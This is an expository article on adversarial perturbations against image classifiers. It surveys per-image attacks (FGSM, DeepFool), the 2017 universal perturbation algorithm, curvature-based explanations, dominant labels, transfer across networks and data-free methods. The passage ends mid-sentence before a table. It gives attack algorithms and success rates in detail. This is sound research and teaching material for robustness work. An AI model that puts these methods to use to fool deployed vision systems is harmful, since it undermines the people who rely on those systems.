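# Universal adversarial perturbations, from untargeted to targeted and input-aware attacks, and the limits of each

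## Adversarial perturbations made for one image, and how attacks are classified

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In image recognition it is usually a pattern of pixel values, often too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker adds to a photograph. Researchers described the first ones for deep networks in 2013. These were per-image perturbations, each computed for one photograph. In 2016 researchers introduced the universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), a single pattern that changes the network's answer for most photographs, including ones not used to compute it. Later attackers also chose which wrong answer the network would give, and eventually made that answer depend on what the photograph shows. All of these attacks use a few ideas that are easiest to see in per-image perturbations.

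### Classifiers, logits and the decision boundary

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, so it can be treated as a point x in a space with that many dimensions. The network computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier's answer, k(x), is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

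The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits are equal. A perturbation crosses it by pushing the leading logit below another logit. Suppose an image's two highest logits are 8.1 for "whale" and 7.9 for "turtle". A perturbation that lowers the first by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15 changes the label to "turtle". The surprising finding in 2013 was that nearly every image is close to the boundary in some direction.

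### Norms and budgets

"Close" needs a measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the norms in common use. The L2 norm of a perturbation r, written ‖r‖₂, is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest change to any single value. A perturbation that alters three values by 3, −4 and 0 has an L2 norm of 5 and an L-infinity norm of 4. (The L0 norm counts how many pixels changed at all.)

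A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is a limit on one of these norms, though some attacks instead limit the region of the image that can change. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses an L-infinity budget of 10 on pixel values from 0 to 255, so each of the image's 150,528 values can change by at most 10. A perturbation that changes every value by 10 has an L2 norm of about 3,880. Other papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes the same budget 10/255, or about 0.04. As Carlini and Wagner concede, none of these norms matches human perception perfectly, so a budget at best approximates the limit of what a person would not notice.

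### Untargeted and targeted objectives

An untargeted attack succeeds if the answer changes, whatever it changes to. In its smallest-perturbation form the problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer t that the attacker chose, the target label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) = t

In both cases x + r must remain a valid image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the logit of any other class exceeds that of the originally predicted class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the logit of t exceeds all the others. The targeted condition is stricter, by an amount that depends on t, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

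An untargeted attack can try every wrong class as a target and keep the smallest resulting perturbation. Something like this is current practice. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) aims some of its runs at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores and counts any misclassification as a success.

*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) separates attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network from those that look for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget. Fixed-budget attacks use the loss J, the quantity that training minimises, which is large when the network gives the label in question a low probability. An untargeted attack maximises J(x + r, y), where y is the correct label, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε. A targeted attack minimises J(x + r, t), where t is the target label, under the same limit.

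### Computing a perturbation for one image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the targeted problem with the L2 norm. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they replaced the requirement that the network output the target label with a penalty. They minimised c‖r‖ plus the loss for the target label, where r is the perturbation, and repeated the search with different values of c to find a small perturbation that still produced the target. They perturbed randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and it then labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.65 percent of the pixel range.

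Their comparison with random noise is perhaps more telling, because it shows that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

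Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason why such small perturbations can change a network's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w·r. If each entry of r is +ε or −ε, with its sign matching that of the corresponding weight, every term in w·r is positive and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of pixel values. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.01 and n = 150,528, the rise is about 15. With random signs, the L-infinity norm would still be 0.01, but the terms would mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical change would be about 0.04. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur in them.

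From this they derived the fast gradient sign method:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction that increases the loss for each pixel value, and the method moves every value in that direction by the full budget in a single step. A targeted attack uses the loss for t and subtracts the step to lower that loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9 percent of the altered digits and a stronger network misclassified 89.4 percent. This budget, a quarter of the pixel range, is large, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. Later attacks take many smaller steps and clip the result to the budget. The best-known variant, projected gradient descent, also starts from a random point.

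The gradient-sign step is fast but wasteful, because it spends the whole budget whether or not the image needs it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked instead for the shortest way to the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, where the sign of f gives the class, that way has an exact formula:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

If an "image" has two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.8), and a classifier has w = (3, 4) and b = −2, then f(x) = 1.8 + 3.2 − 2 = 3 and ‖w‖₂² = 25. The step is r = −(3/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.36, −0.48), with an L2 norm of 0.6. It leads to (0.24, 0.32), where f = 0. This point is on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the perturbation by 2 percent to cross it, and f becomes −0.06.

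The gradient-sign method would lower both pixels by the same amount, reaching the boundary at 3/7, or about 0.43. This step has an L2 norm of about 0.61, slightly larger than DeepFool's 0.6, but its L-infinity norm is about 0.43, compared with DeepFool's 0.48. DeepFool's step is the shortest possible in the L2 norm, and the gradient-sign step is the shortest possible in the L-infinity norm.

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class and moves the image toward the nearest one. Real networks have curved boundaries, so the algorithm treats the network as linear around the current image, takes a step, and repeats from the new point until the label changes, usually within three rounds. The result is not guaranteed to be the true minimum. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average perturbation had 0.19 percent of the image's own L2 norm,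 against 4.7 percent for the gradient-sign method. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image, and the gradient-sign method took 80. The size comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because the gradient-sign method is not designed around the L2 norm. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both in L-infinity on four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were two to three times smaller.

Per-image perturbations still work, even on networks trained on perturbed images to resist them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet classifiers trained this way. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 79.7 to 62.3 percent and the weakest one's from 71.0 to 42.2 percent.

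### Measures of success, and what the attacker knows

For a pattern applied to many images, the usual measure is the fooling ratio, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. The targeted fooling ratio is the share of inputs that receive the target label. The two can come apart in either direction. Take five images, two patterns, and the target label "ostrich":

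| Prediction on the clean image | With pattern A | With pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| whale | turtle | ostrich |
| truck | van | ostrich |
| lion | dog | lion |
| teapot | cup | teapot |
| ostrich | goose | ostrich |

Pattern A has a fooling ratio of 100 percent and a targeted fooling ratio of zero. Pattern B changes two of the five labels, so its fooling ratio is 40 percent. Its targeted fooling ratio depends on the definition, because three images end up as "ostrich" but one of them was an ostrich already. Zhang and colleagues define the measure over all images and would report three out of five, or 60 percent. Weng and colleagues leave out images of the target class and would report two out of four, or 50 percent. The difference is tiny with a thousand classes but larger with five or ten.

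Both measures differ from a loss of accuracy. The fooling ratio compares the new prediction with the old one, not with the correct label, so a perturbation that corrects a mistake also counts as fooling the model. For models that produce text, papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of inputs for which the output matches the attacker's target. Each paper sets its own criterion for a match.

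The methods so far are all white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute gradients. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) distinguishes two approaches for a black-box attacker, who lacks this access. The attacker can query the model repeatedly and refine the perturbation from its responses, or can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker controls, and hope that it also works on the model under attack. A perturbation is said to transfer if it succeeds on a model other than the surrogate.

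Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer in 2013 and found that it was weak unless the perturbations were enlarged. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Perturbations that always fooled the first network caused a 5.9 percent error rate on the second, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43 percent, while noise of that size still caused under 3 percent.

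### The limits of a perturbation made for one image

The attacks above compute a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, identified this as the basic restriction, because each new image requires a new optimisation from scratch, with full knowledge of the model. In the two-pixel example, the step (−0.36, −0.48) lowers f by exactly 3, which is enough to change the label of the image it was computed for. At the image (0.9, 0.9), where f is 4.3, the same step leaves f at 1.3 and the label unchanged, and it moves any image already on the other side of the boundary further from it. In a deep network the best direction also varies from image to image, and a perturbation made for one image fools far fewer others than one designed to work on many images.

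These attacks can take a lot of computation. Scionis and colleagues allow each attack up to 1,000 passes through the model per image, and between 4,000 and 12,000 for a full set of attacks. Those limits are for a careful evaluation, and an attacker who would accept any wrong answer could use far fewer passes. Attacks on speech take longer. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites about an hour to produce a single adversarial recording with one method of the time.

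Faster computers shorten the time needed to compute a perturbation, but the attacker must still have the input first. Gong and colleagues point to systems that process speech or market data as it arrives, where an attacker who waits for the whole input can no longer alter its beginning. Similarly, an attacker cannot optimise against a frame that a camera on a moving car has not yet taken. The restriction persists in attacks on commercial multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes earlier targeted attacks on these models as mostly specific to one sample and hard to reuse.

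Attacks can be classified by whether the perturbation works on inputs the attacker did not have when computing it, whether it works on models other than the one it was computed on, and how much control it gives the attacker over the output. Per-image perturbations do badly on unseen inputs and unevenly on other models, but they give the attacker almost complete control over the output. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks succeeded on every image they tried, including on networks with a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent.

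An attack can do better on one of these questions without doing better on the others. *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier method that uses a single pattern to make a model give many different chosen answers across many images. This gives the attacker a lot of control over the answers, but only for the images used to compute the pattern.

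## One perturbation for almost every image: the 2017 experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations in a paper released as a preprint in 2016 and presented at a computer vision conference in 2017. They computed one perturbation for each of several networks. A single perturbation can fool a network on many images, but the attack is untargeted, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the network gives.

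They call a perturbation v universal if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x is a random natural photograph, ξ is the maximum size of the perturbation v, measured in the ℓp norm, and δ is the share of photographs on which v may fail. The second condition requires a fooling ratio of at least 1 − δ, which is hard to achieve because the attacker must choose v before seeing x. The definition does not fix δ, and *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that there is no natural cutoff at which a perturbation becomes universal.

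### The algorithm

The attacker needs white-box access to the network and a set X of sample images. The pattern v starts at zero, and the algorithm goes through X one image at a time:

1. Add the current v to the image. If the network's label has already changed, move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push that carries the image, with v already added, over the decision boundary.
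3. Add this push to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest pattern that does not. With an L-infinity budget this means clipping every value to between −ξ and ξ. With an L2 budget it means shrinking the whole pattern in proportion.

After each pass through X, the algorithm measures the fooling ratio on X. It stops if the ratio exceeds 1 − δ and otherwise starts another pass.

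A small example has three images of two pixels each and an L-infinity budget of 10. If the boundary near each image is straight, the label changes once a weighted sum of the two pixel changes, v₁ and v₂, reaches a threshold. Because the weights in each row below form a vector of length 1, the smallest push that reaches the threshold is the shortfall multiplied by the weights.

| Image | Label changes when | Shortfall | Push | v afterwards |
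|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale | v₁ ≥ 6 | 6 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| truck | 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ ≥ 8.6 | 5 | (3, 4) | (9, 4) |
| lion | 0.8v₁ + 0.6v₂ ≥ 12.1 | 2.5 | (2, 1.5) | (11, 5.5), clipped to (10, 5.5) |

The truck needs a push of 5 instead of 8.6 because the pattern made for the whale already moves it part of the way. After clipping, the pattern no longer fools the network on the lion, whose weighted sum at (10, 5.5) is 11.3, short of the required 12.1. The pattern still works on two of the three images, so an attacker with a target of 60 percent would stop here. An attacker who wanted all three would need further passes, which would slowly raise v₂ while v₁ stayed at its limit. This is harder in real networks, since a push for one image can undo the change for another.

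The algorithm looks for any pattern that is small enough rather than the smallest one, so the result depends on the order of the images. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X five times for GoogLeNet, they got five patterns that look alike but are almost perpendicular as vectors, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. A network evidently has many universal perturbations.

### Results on six networks

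The experiment covered six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, the researchers computed a pattern from 10,000 training images, about ten per class. They then measured the fooling ratio on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used.

| Network | Fooling ratio, L2 budget of 2,000 | Fooling ratio, L-infinity budget of 10 |
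|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Both budgets are small compared with the norms of the images, which average about 50,000 in L2 and about 250 in L-infinity. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, changes each color value by about 5.

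The patterns did nearly as well on new images as on those in X. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, for VGG-19 under the L2 budget. It is less clear how much the table shows about the networks themselves. VGG-16 looks like the most vulnerable of the six under the L2 budget but the second most robust under the L-infinity budget, where it was fooled on 78.3 percent of images. A later attack with the same L-infinity limit fooled it on 98.4 percent, so the lower figure probably reflects the algorithm more than the network.

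With a smaller set X of only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the pattern still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 percent of the validation set. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, reran the 2017 method with the L-infinity budget of 10 and reached only 15.9 percent on GoogLeNet from 500 images, and 55.0 percent from 10,000. On ResNet-152 they got 57.4 percent, compared with 84.0 in the original, but on the two larger VGG networks they came within about three points of the original figures. The cause of the gap is unclear. With their own method, they fooled GoogLeNet on 88.1 percent of images using a pattern computed from 500, which confirmed the underlying idea that a few hundred images are enough.

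### Why one direction works for so many images

To test whether any perturbation of this size would work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the universal pattern for CaffeNet with five alternatives, scaling each to various L2 norms. At a norm of 2,000, the universal pattern fooled the network on 85 percent of images and a random vector on 10 percent. The other four alternatives were a DeepFool perturbation made for one randomly picked image, a gradient-sign perturbation made for one image, the sum of the per-image perturbations over X, and the average ImageNet picture. According to the team's conference poster, no alternative exceeded 45 percent at equal norm. Summing many per-image perturbations is therefore not enough to match the universal pattern, and it seems to matter that the algorithm updates the pattern only on images it does not yet fool.

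The gap between 85 and 10 percent carries information about the shape of the boundary. Earlier theory had established that the norm of the random noise needed to fool an image grows as √d times the image's distance to the boundary, where d is the number of pixel values. For ImageNet this comes to about 20,000. If the boundary near one image faced in a direction unrelated to the boundary near another, the best universal pattern would need to be about that large too. It needs only a tenth of that. (It is still much larger than a per-image perturbation. With √d at about 388, a figure of 20,000 implies a typical distance to the boundary of about 50, and the universal pattern is some forty times as long.)

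To look for the shared structure, the researchers computed the smallest adversarial perturbation r(x) for each validation image. This vector meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows the boundary's orientation near that image. They scaled each r(x) to length 1 and used the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix N.

The singular values of a matrix show how closely its columns align. Two perpendicular columns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have singular values of 1 and 1. The columns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) point in similar directions, and their singular values are about 1.34 and 0.45. Squaring these gives 1.8 and 0.2, so a single direction accounts for 90 percent of the columns' combined squared length. For CaffeNet, the singular values of N fell quickly, while those of a matrix with random columns fell slowly. Most of the boundary's orientations near natural images therefore lie close to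 a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

To test this subspace, the researchers picked a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the 100 leading directions and added it to images that had not been used to find those directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for a random vector in the full space. This is good evidence that the subspace matters, though 38 percent is well below the algorithm's 85 percent. The researchers attribute the gap to the algorithm choosing the best direction in the subspace, whereas the test used a random one.

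### The later theory: curved boundaries

The same group soon found this account incomplete. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues worked out what two simple models of the boundary imply.

In the first model, the boundary near each image is flat, and the perpendiculars to these boundaries all lie in an m-dimensional subspace. The proof for this model shows that a step of length √(em)/δ in some direction fools a share 1 − δ of the images, where length is measured in units of the distance to the boundary and e is the constant 2.718. The attacker may have to add the step to some images and subtract it from others, because a step that moves images on one side across a flat boundary moves images on the other side further from it.

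This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is 999, and fooling 85 percent of images could take a perturbation about 347 times the distance to the boundary, only slightly better than the roughly 388 times for random noise. The bound is worse for deep networks, where m is usually larger than the number of classes, yet the perturbation found for CaffeNet needed to be only about 40 times that distance.

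In the second model, the boundary can curve around the image. Suppose an image lies 1 unit from the nearest point of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the image can move parallel to it forever without crossing. If the region with the image's label is a disc of radius 50, the image crosses the boundary after moving sideways about 10 units, and with a radius of 5 it crosses after 3. The image crosses whether it moves forwards or backwards along that line, so the attacker no longer needs to choose between adding and subtracting the perturbation. If the boundary curves this way around many images along the same direction, one step in that direction takes all of them across, even if their nearest boundary points lie in different directions.

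The corresponding theorem assumes an m-dimensional subspace in which, for almost every image, the boundary has a curvature of at least κ along most directions. A universal perturbation then exists with a norm of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, which is small when the curvature is large. The proof also implies that random vectors from this subspace should be universal, which gives a way to construct such perturbations.

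Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small network, using the ten-class CIFAR-10 images. They measured the boundary's curvature near 100 training images and kept the directions in which it was largest on average. Random vectors from these directions fooled the network on nearly 85 percent of unseen images, at a fifth of the norm that random noise would need. The 2017 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. The patterns it had produced for CaffeNet and LeNet also lay along strongly curved directions, although the algorithm does not use curvature. The boundary was almost flat along random directions. The existence of a whole subspace of such vectors also explains why one network has so many different universal patterns, and why retraining it on a handful of them helps only a little.

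The curvature account fits neural networks well, but it is not a general law. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, points out that how easily a classifier can be fooled on an image depends on the image's distance to the decision boundary, and that a curved boundary need not be closer than a flat one. In neural networks, the curved directions and the vulnerable directions happen to coincide, and the theory does not explain why training produces these directions.

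Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, proposed that the network uses these directions to classify. They repeated the curvature analysis one class at a time. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found a direction, visible as a faint diamond pattern, that raised the score for "frog" in almost any picture. When they added the pattern to a deer, the network classified it as a frog. Along this direction, the frog score followed a curve of nearly the same shape in each picture. The rest of the picture mainly shifted the curve up or down, so the direction contributed to the score almost independently of the other image content. Directions of negative curvature pushed pictures out of a class, and flat directions had hardly any effect.

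Jetley and colleagues then removed everything from the test images except their components along the most curved directions. In many cases, relatively few of these directions were enough for the network to make its usual decisions. DeepFool, gradient-sign and universal perturbations were concentrated in the same directions. On this view, a universal perturbation adds too much of a feature that the network has learned to rely on, and suppressing that feature as a defence will reduce accuracy. The curvature measurements come from small images. Measuring curvature for ImageNet networks took too much computation, so the researchers extracted the directions from a collection of DeepFool perturbations instead.

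### Dominant labels

One might expect the wrong answers from an untargeted attack to be scattered over the 1,000 classes. They are not. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from class i to class j whenever most images of class i received label j under the pattern. The graph fell apart into separate groups, and within each group nearly all the arrows led to one label. One group took in household objects such as pillows, microwaves, refrigerators and wardrobes. The paper's opening illustration has the same character. It pairs nine photographs, among them a joystick, a balloon and a flagpole, with the labels they received under the pattern, and eight of the nine labels are breeds of dog. (The ninth is a jay.)

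The researchers called the favoured answers dominant labels. The main limit of the 2017 attack is that an attacker can find out afterwards which labels dominate but cannot choose them. The wrong answers are also less varied than one might expect from the fooling ratio, because a pattern that changes 80 percent of labels may produce only a few different ones.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that perturbed images receive these labels because the labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere. Zhang, Benz and colleagues disputed this in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021). They attacked VGG-16 with a stronger method that fooled the network on 97.4 percent of images, and 90.1 percent of all images received the label "brain coral". If the size of the regions were the whole explanation, brain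 coral would fill about nine tenths of the space, and random noise should often lead there too. But when they added noise strong enough to change 42.7 percent of the labels, only 50 of 50,000 images became brain coral, which is what one would expect if all classes were equally likely.

For their second piece of evidence, which is harder to dismiss, they computed patterns from images of a single class. These worked almost as well as patterns computed from all classes, but the dominant label changed with the training class. The regions of the network did not change, so their size cannot determine the dominant label.

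Zhang, Benz and colleagues acknowledge that the first argument depends on two assumptions the original researchers never stated, that only size matters and that the share of wrong answers is proportional to size. A weaker version of the guess could still be consistent with the noise test. Random noise moves an image mostly along directions that the network ignores, so it reveals little about how large the brain coral region is within the small subspace of sensitive directions. But this weaker version would not by itself explain why the label depends on the training class.

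For their own explanation, they first fed VGG-16 the perturbation alone and compared the logits with the average logits for perturbed photographs. The two rankings of classes matched almost exactly. They then compared the network's internal response to a perturbed photograph with its responses to the photograph alone and to the perturbation alone. The response to the perturbed photograph resembled the photograph's in the first few layers and the perturbation's in most of the later ones. The resemblance to the perturbation's response grew, along with the fooling ratio, as the attack's optimisation went on. In effect, the network classifies the perturbation and the photograph acts as noise, even though the photograph is far larger in magnitude.

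This account convincingly explains what happens inside the network, but not why an optimisation with no target should end up there. Maximising the resemblance directly gave worse results, with 80.2 percent on ResNet-152 against 90.2 percent for the version that only pushes the output away from the original. The findings of Jetley and colleagues suggest one explanation. If the directions that affect nearly all images each belong to a particular class, an algorithm searching for such a direction will arrive at a class even without a target.

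Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, propose another explanation, based on neural collapse, in which a network late in training gives all images of one class nearly the same features in its last layer. Because differences between images have largely vanished at that layer, one pattern can move them all together. When they attacked this layer, the features of perturbed images gathered around a single direction, which corresponds to a dominant label. None of these explanations provides a rule for predicting the label before running the attack.

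### Resistant images and transfer to other networks

Different universal perturbations tend to fail on the same images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed five perturbations for VGG-16 in separate runs and counted the validation images whose labels did not change. Two of the perturbations failed on 1,282 and 1,307 images, and 1,028 of these were the same, compared with about 34 expected by chance. There was also overlap across networks. One perturbation failed on 4,745 images on GoogLeNet and another failed on 4,890 on ResNet-152, with 2,749 in common, compared with about 464 expected by chance. From a preliminary look, the resistant images seem to contain more edges, strong contrasts and repetitive textures. A fooling ratio of 90 percent therefore does not give an attacker a 90 percent chance of fooling the network on a particular photograph.

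The other surprise of the 2017 experiment was that the perturbations partly transferred to other networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their six L-infinity patterns on the five networks it had not been made for. Fooling ratios ranged from 39.2 percent, for a GoogLeNet pattern on VGG-16, to 74.0 percent, for a CaffeNet pattern on VGG-F. The VGG-16 pattern transferred best overall, with a fooling ratio above 55 percent on every network. The patterns for VGG-F and CaffeNet had the highest fooling ratios on the networks they were made for but reached only 39.9 to 48.4 percent on the four larger networks, so success on the original network was a poor guide to transfer.

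The curvature theory could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the curved subspace of LeNet with that of a second network trained on the same images, and found that their leading directions nearly coincided. They also found that directions computed for CaffeNet were mostly curved for VGG-16 too. Networks trained on the same task appear to rely on some of the same features, and a perturbation transfers to the extent that it uses those features.

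### Newer attacks and newer architectures

Later attackers mostly gave up the rule of treating one image at a time. They take a batch of images and adjust the pattern directly to raise the average loss:

maximise (1/n) Σ J(xᵢ + v, k(xᵢ)) subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

After each step they clip v to the budget. This is a fixed-budget attack like those used on single images, but averaged over many images. It is also much faster than the 2017 algorithm. Zhang, Benz and colleagues estimate that the 2017 algorithm needs several hours on a single graphics processor, while their own batch method, which reduces the similarity between the logits before and after the perturbation, needs about a minute.

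Before each update of the pattern v, the 2025 method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues slightly alters the network's weights, and then alters the images, so that the network classifies the current batch more confidently. It then updates v to raise the altered network's loss on the altered images. The permitted alterations grow during the run. A pattern that succeeds against many slightly different networks should depend less on the quirks of any one of them. With 10,000 images and the usual L-infinity budget of 10, fooling ratios on five older networks ranged from 92.9 percent on ResNet-152 to 98.4 percent on VGG-16. With 500 images they ranged from 83.9 to 96.8 percent. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses no real images and instead gets its training samples from the pattern itself.

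Transfer has improved less evenly. Across the same five networks, the 2025 patterns had fooling ratios between 38.9 percent (from AlexNet to ResNet-152) and 95.5 percent (from VGG-19 to VGG-16) on networks they had not been made for. The ratios for the re-run 2017 method were between 22.1 and 64.6 percent. The near-perfect cases are between similar networks, and between dissimilar ones the attack may still fail on more than half of the images.

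All of these are convolutional networks, which process a picture with small filters that slide across it. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, divide the picture into patches and relate them to one another using a mechanism called attention. Transformers are somewhat harder to attack. With full access, Ye and colleagues fooled three DeiT transformers on 83.5 to 92.5 percent of images, against 96.4 percent for ResNet-50, a convolutional network similar in size to one of the three.

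The difference is much larger when the attacker has to rely on transfer. Patterns made for convolutional networks fooled the DeiT models on only 12.7 to 32.3 percent of images. Patterns made for one DeiT model did little better on another, at 20.5 to 36.8 percent, so the difference in design cannot be the only reason transfer is weak. Patterns made for DeiT models fooled convolutional networks on 22.5 to 56.7 percent of images. The 2025 method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues does better in this direction. Patterns computed on four transformers fooled the five convolutional networks on an average of 39.5 to 54.6 percent of images, depending on the transformer.

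The most recent results come from an attack that uses no gradients. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) start with a population of candidate patterns, keep those that cause the most misclassifications for their size, and combine and randomly alter them to produce the next generation. After 64 generations, the resulting perturbation reduced accuracy from 76.1 to 30.9 percent for ResNet-50, from 69.8 to 40.6 for GoogLeNet, and from 81.1 to 58.2 for the transformer ViT-B/16. These figures are not directly comparable with the fooling ratios above, because they measure lost accuracy and because the method penalises the pattern's overall size, whereas the other attacks impose a hard limit of 10 on each value. Within this experiment, the transformer was again the most robust, losing 23 points while ResNet-50 lost 45.

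## One perturbation that forces one chosen label

An attacker who uses the 2017 algorithm needs thousands of sample images and cannot choose which wrong label the network gives. Researchers first looked for ways to compute universal perturbations without those images. In 2020 a group at KAIST in South Korea showed how to choose the label as well, using photographs from outside the network's training data. Their method came from an experiment suggesting that a universal perturbation acts like a faint picture of the target class, which people barely notice but which affects the network's output more than the original image does.

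### Perturbations computed without images

The rerun by Zhang, Xu and colleagues showed that the 2017 algorithm does much worse with few images. Companies that run image classifiers seldom publish their training data, so an attacker may not have even a few hundred training images.

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, did without training images altogether. An attacker with no images has no labels to change, so they attacked the network's intermediate layers instead. Each convolutional layer responds to its input with numbers called activations, which are large where the layer's filters find the shapes they match. If a perturbation makes many filters respond at once, the activations carry less information about the photograph. The next layer then works from corrupted input, and the damage accumulates until the label changes. The objective is:

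minimise −log( a₁(v) · a₂(v) · … · a_K(v) ) subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 10

Here aᵢ(v) is the mean activation of layer i when the network receives the pattern v alone, and K is the number of layers attacked. The search starts from a random pattern, follows the gradient and clips the result to the budget after each step.

Mopuri and Garg found that multiplying the activations gave stronger patterns than adding them. Suppose two layers have mean activations of 10 and 1. Adding 1 to either activation raises the sum equally, but adding it to the larger one raises the product from 10 to 11, while adding it to the smaller one raises the product from 10 to 20. The product therefore gives more weight to increases in layers that the pattern hardly affects yet.

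These image-free patterns depend less on the training data than the 2017 patterns do. Mopuri and Garg tested patterns made for ImageNet networks on networks of the same design trained on Places-205, a collection of scenes. For VGG-16, the fooling ratio fell by 18.9 percentage points for the 2017 pattern and changed by only 4.0 for the image-free pattern. But the image-free pattern had a lower fooling ratio on ImageNet to begin with, and subtracting these changes from the published ImageNet figures still leaves the 2017 pattern ahead, at about 59 percent to 43 percent.

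*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) introduced a successor, GD-UAP, that corrected a mismatch in this method. During the search, the network receives only the pattern, with values between −10 and 10, but during the attack it also receives a photograph with values up to 255. GD-UAP therefore adds random noise with the same average and range as real photographs during the search. This raised the fooling ratio from 45.5 to 63.1 percent on VGG-16 and from 58.6 to 71.4 percent on GoogLeNet. Replacing the noise with real training images, while keeping the same loss, raised the ratio on VGG-16 to 77.8 percent. Even the "data-free" version checks its progress on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection to decide when to stop.

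Because the loss does not use labels, it also works on networks that do other tasks. For one network that divides pictures into regions, such as road and sky, a GD-UAP pattern lowered the score for overlap with the correct regions from 46.2 to 10.4.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared the published fooling ratios, all with an L-infinity budget of 10:

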